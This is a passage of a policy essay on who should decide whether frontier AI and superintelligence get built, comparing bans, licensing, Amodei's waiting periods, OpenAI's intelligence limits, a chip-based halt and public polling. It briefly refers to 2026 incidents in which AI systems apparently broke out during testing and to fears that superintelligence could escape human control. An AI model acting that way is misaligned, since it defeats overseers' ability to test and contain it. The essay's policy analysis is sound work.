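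American states have concentrated on disclosure. California requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and give the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier California bill would also have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Neither state requires developers to get permission before training a model. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has tried to scrap most state rules on AI.

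On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary national agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could help the public by revealing that a company had broken its own rules. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and the companies still decide what to build.

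### Proposals to change who decides

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. Later proposals rely less on voluntary cooperation and differ in who would give permission, what the developer would have to show, and what would happen until permission was given.

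| Proposal | Who would decide | What would have to be true | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Nobody could give permission | Nothing would be enough | Only narrow systems |
| Statement of October 2025 | Not specified | Scientists agree that it is safe, and the public supports it | No superintelligence |
| Ten-year halt built into chips | Governments, through chip makers | Ten years have passed | People keep using existing models |
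| National licence | An independent public body | The developer meets the body's conditions | No development without a licence |
| Amodei's proposed law | The company before training, a regulator before release | The model is not too dangerous | Development continues, with waiting periods |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Not specified | Safeguards are ready for the next level of intelligence | Development continues up to the limit |

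Yampolskiy favours a permanent ban over a pause because he thinks no amount of further work would make a superintelligence controllable. If so, a licensing body would have nothing to do. But if he is wrong, a permanent ban could deny every later generation a technology that people had learned to make safe.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the October 2025 statement. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that governments would lift only after there was "broad scientific consensus" that the technology would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Like the cloning treaty that Annas and his colleagues proposed, this would require developers to make their case before starting. It would also require both experts and the people at risk to agree. However, the statement doesn't say who would decide whether a consensus existed. Consensus can't mean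 unanimity, because Yampolskiy would presumably never agree, and a government eager for the technology could declare a consensus too early.

Licensing would give that judgment to a named body. In 2023 the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies that develop advanced general models. A licence could also set conditions for how a company tests its models, which would address the incidents of 2026. The body would need staff who understood the technology and did not expect to work for the companies later.

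Amodei's proposals have become stricter. In September 2026, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI said it would do the same. On 30 November he published a second essay with five principles for a federal law. UA.News reports that companies would have to assess the risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous.

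Amodei also wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun to wait 14 days, with an exception for safety work. The longer delay would give people time to study a model before it influenced the next one. But the regulator's power to refuse would apply to release, and the company would still decide whether to train and test. The break-ins happened during testing, so a regulator should be able to refuse permission for testing too.

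A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each new level. They argued that even an obedient system could become hard to control once people no longer understood its decisions. The limits would require measuring how far a system's intelligence exceeds a person's, but intelligence isn't a single quantity like the tonnage of particles in a climate test.

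### Agreement between countries

A national licence would bind only one country's companies. Yampolskiy wants the United States and China to press their leading companies to stop at the same time. He thinks this is in both governments' own interest, because neither would stay in charge after creating something more capable than all of humanity. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could make a pact without trust if it had shared warning signs and brakes that each side could enforce.

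Chips might provide such a brake. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that chip makers stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. One of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, suggested a halt of perhaps ten years in an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Training a frontier model requires huge data centres, and a few companies dominate much of the chip supply, so inspectors would have fewer places to watch than in biology. Like the 1946 proposal to control uranium, the plan restricts something a cheat can't do without. Governments would also have to deal with the training chips that companies already own.

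The two governments have shown little interest in a halt, and Nautilus reports that both have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. In September they agreed to talks and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Other leaders raised the subject at the United Nations that month. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation urgently required practical solutions.

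### Reasons to oppose restrictions

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but can't stop alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. He told AFP that a government that lets companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" is failing in its duty.

Events in autumn 2026 partly support him. OpenAI stopped most training and evaluation of its capable models in September and said that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. But OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, and neither company's investors removed its chief executive. Companies can apparently withstand a pause of weeks, but this doesn't show that they could withstand one of years.

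Opponents make the same argument about countries. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Two consecutive 90-day waiting periods could use up a six-month lead if China did not wait too. The loss would probably be smaller, because people could continue the research without the new model's help. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. This is a good reason to negotiate, but they may not believe they are about to destroy it.

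Delay could also lead to more deaths. If more powerful AI would prevent 1 percent of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, postponing it by one year would mean about 600,000 more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. Someone who accepts the median researcher's estimate of 5 percent for that risk could easily believe that a year of safety work would do that, but anyone who thinks the whole risk is smaller than 1 in 13,000 should oppose the delay.

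Other critics fear the regulator more than the technology. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks the leading companies would write the rules and keep newcomers out. Freedom Bunker quotes his description of the plan as "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

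Le Pogam has a commercial interest in light regulation, but the companies he criticises also have an interest in rules that suit them. His worry about officials applies especially to the chip proposal. Holliday says that the new chips could be set up to run only approved models, and whoever approved the models would have great power over what other people's computers could do. A regulator would be less dangerous if it could only refuse training runs above a certain size, and had to publish its reasons and answer to the courts. Leaving the decision to the handful of executives who now make it would also keep power concentrated.

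### What the public says

The Future of Life Institute released a survey of 2,000 American adults with its October 2025 statement. About 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but Häggström cites other polls that also suggest most people in the West want to slow AI development.

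Like the survey on virus research, this one doesn't show what people would think after hearing both sides. It also groups people who want proof of safety with people who would reject the technology even with proof. The two groups would disagree about whether a licensing body should let a safe system go ahead. Still, even if the survey had a large error, very few Americans would favour the arrangement under which companies trained their models in 2025.
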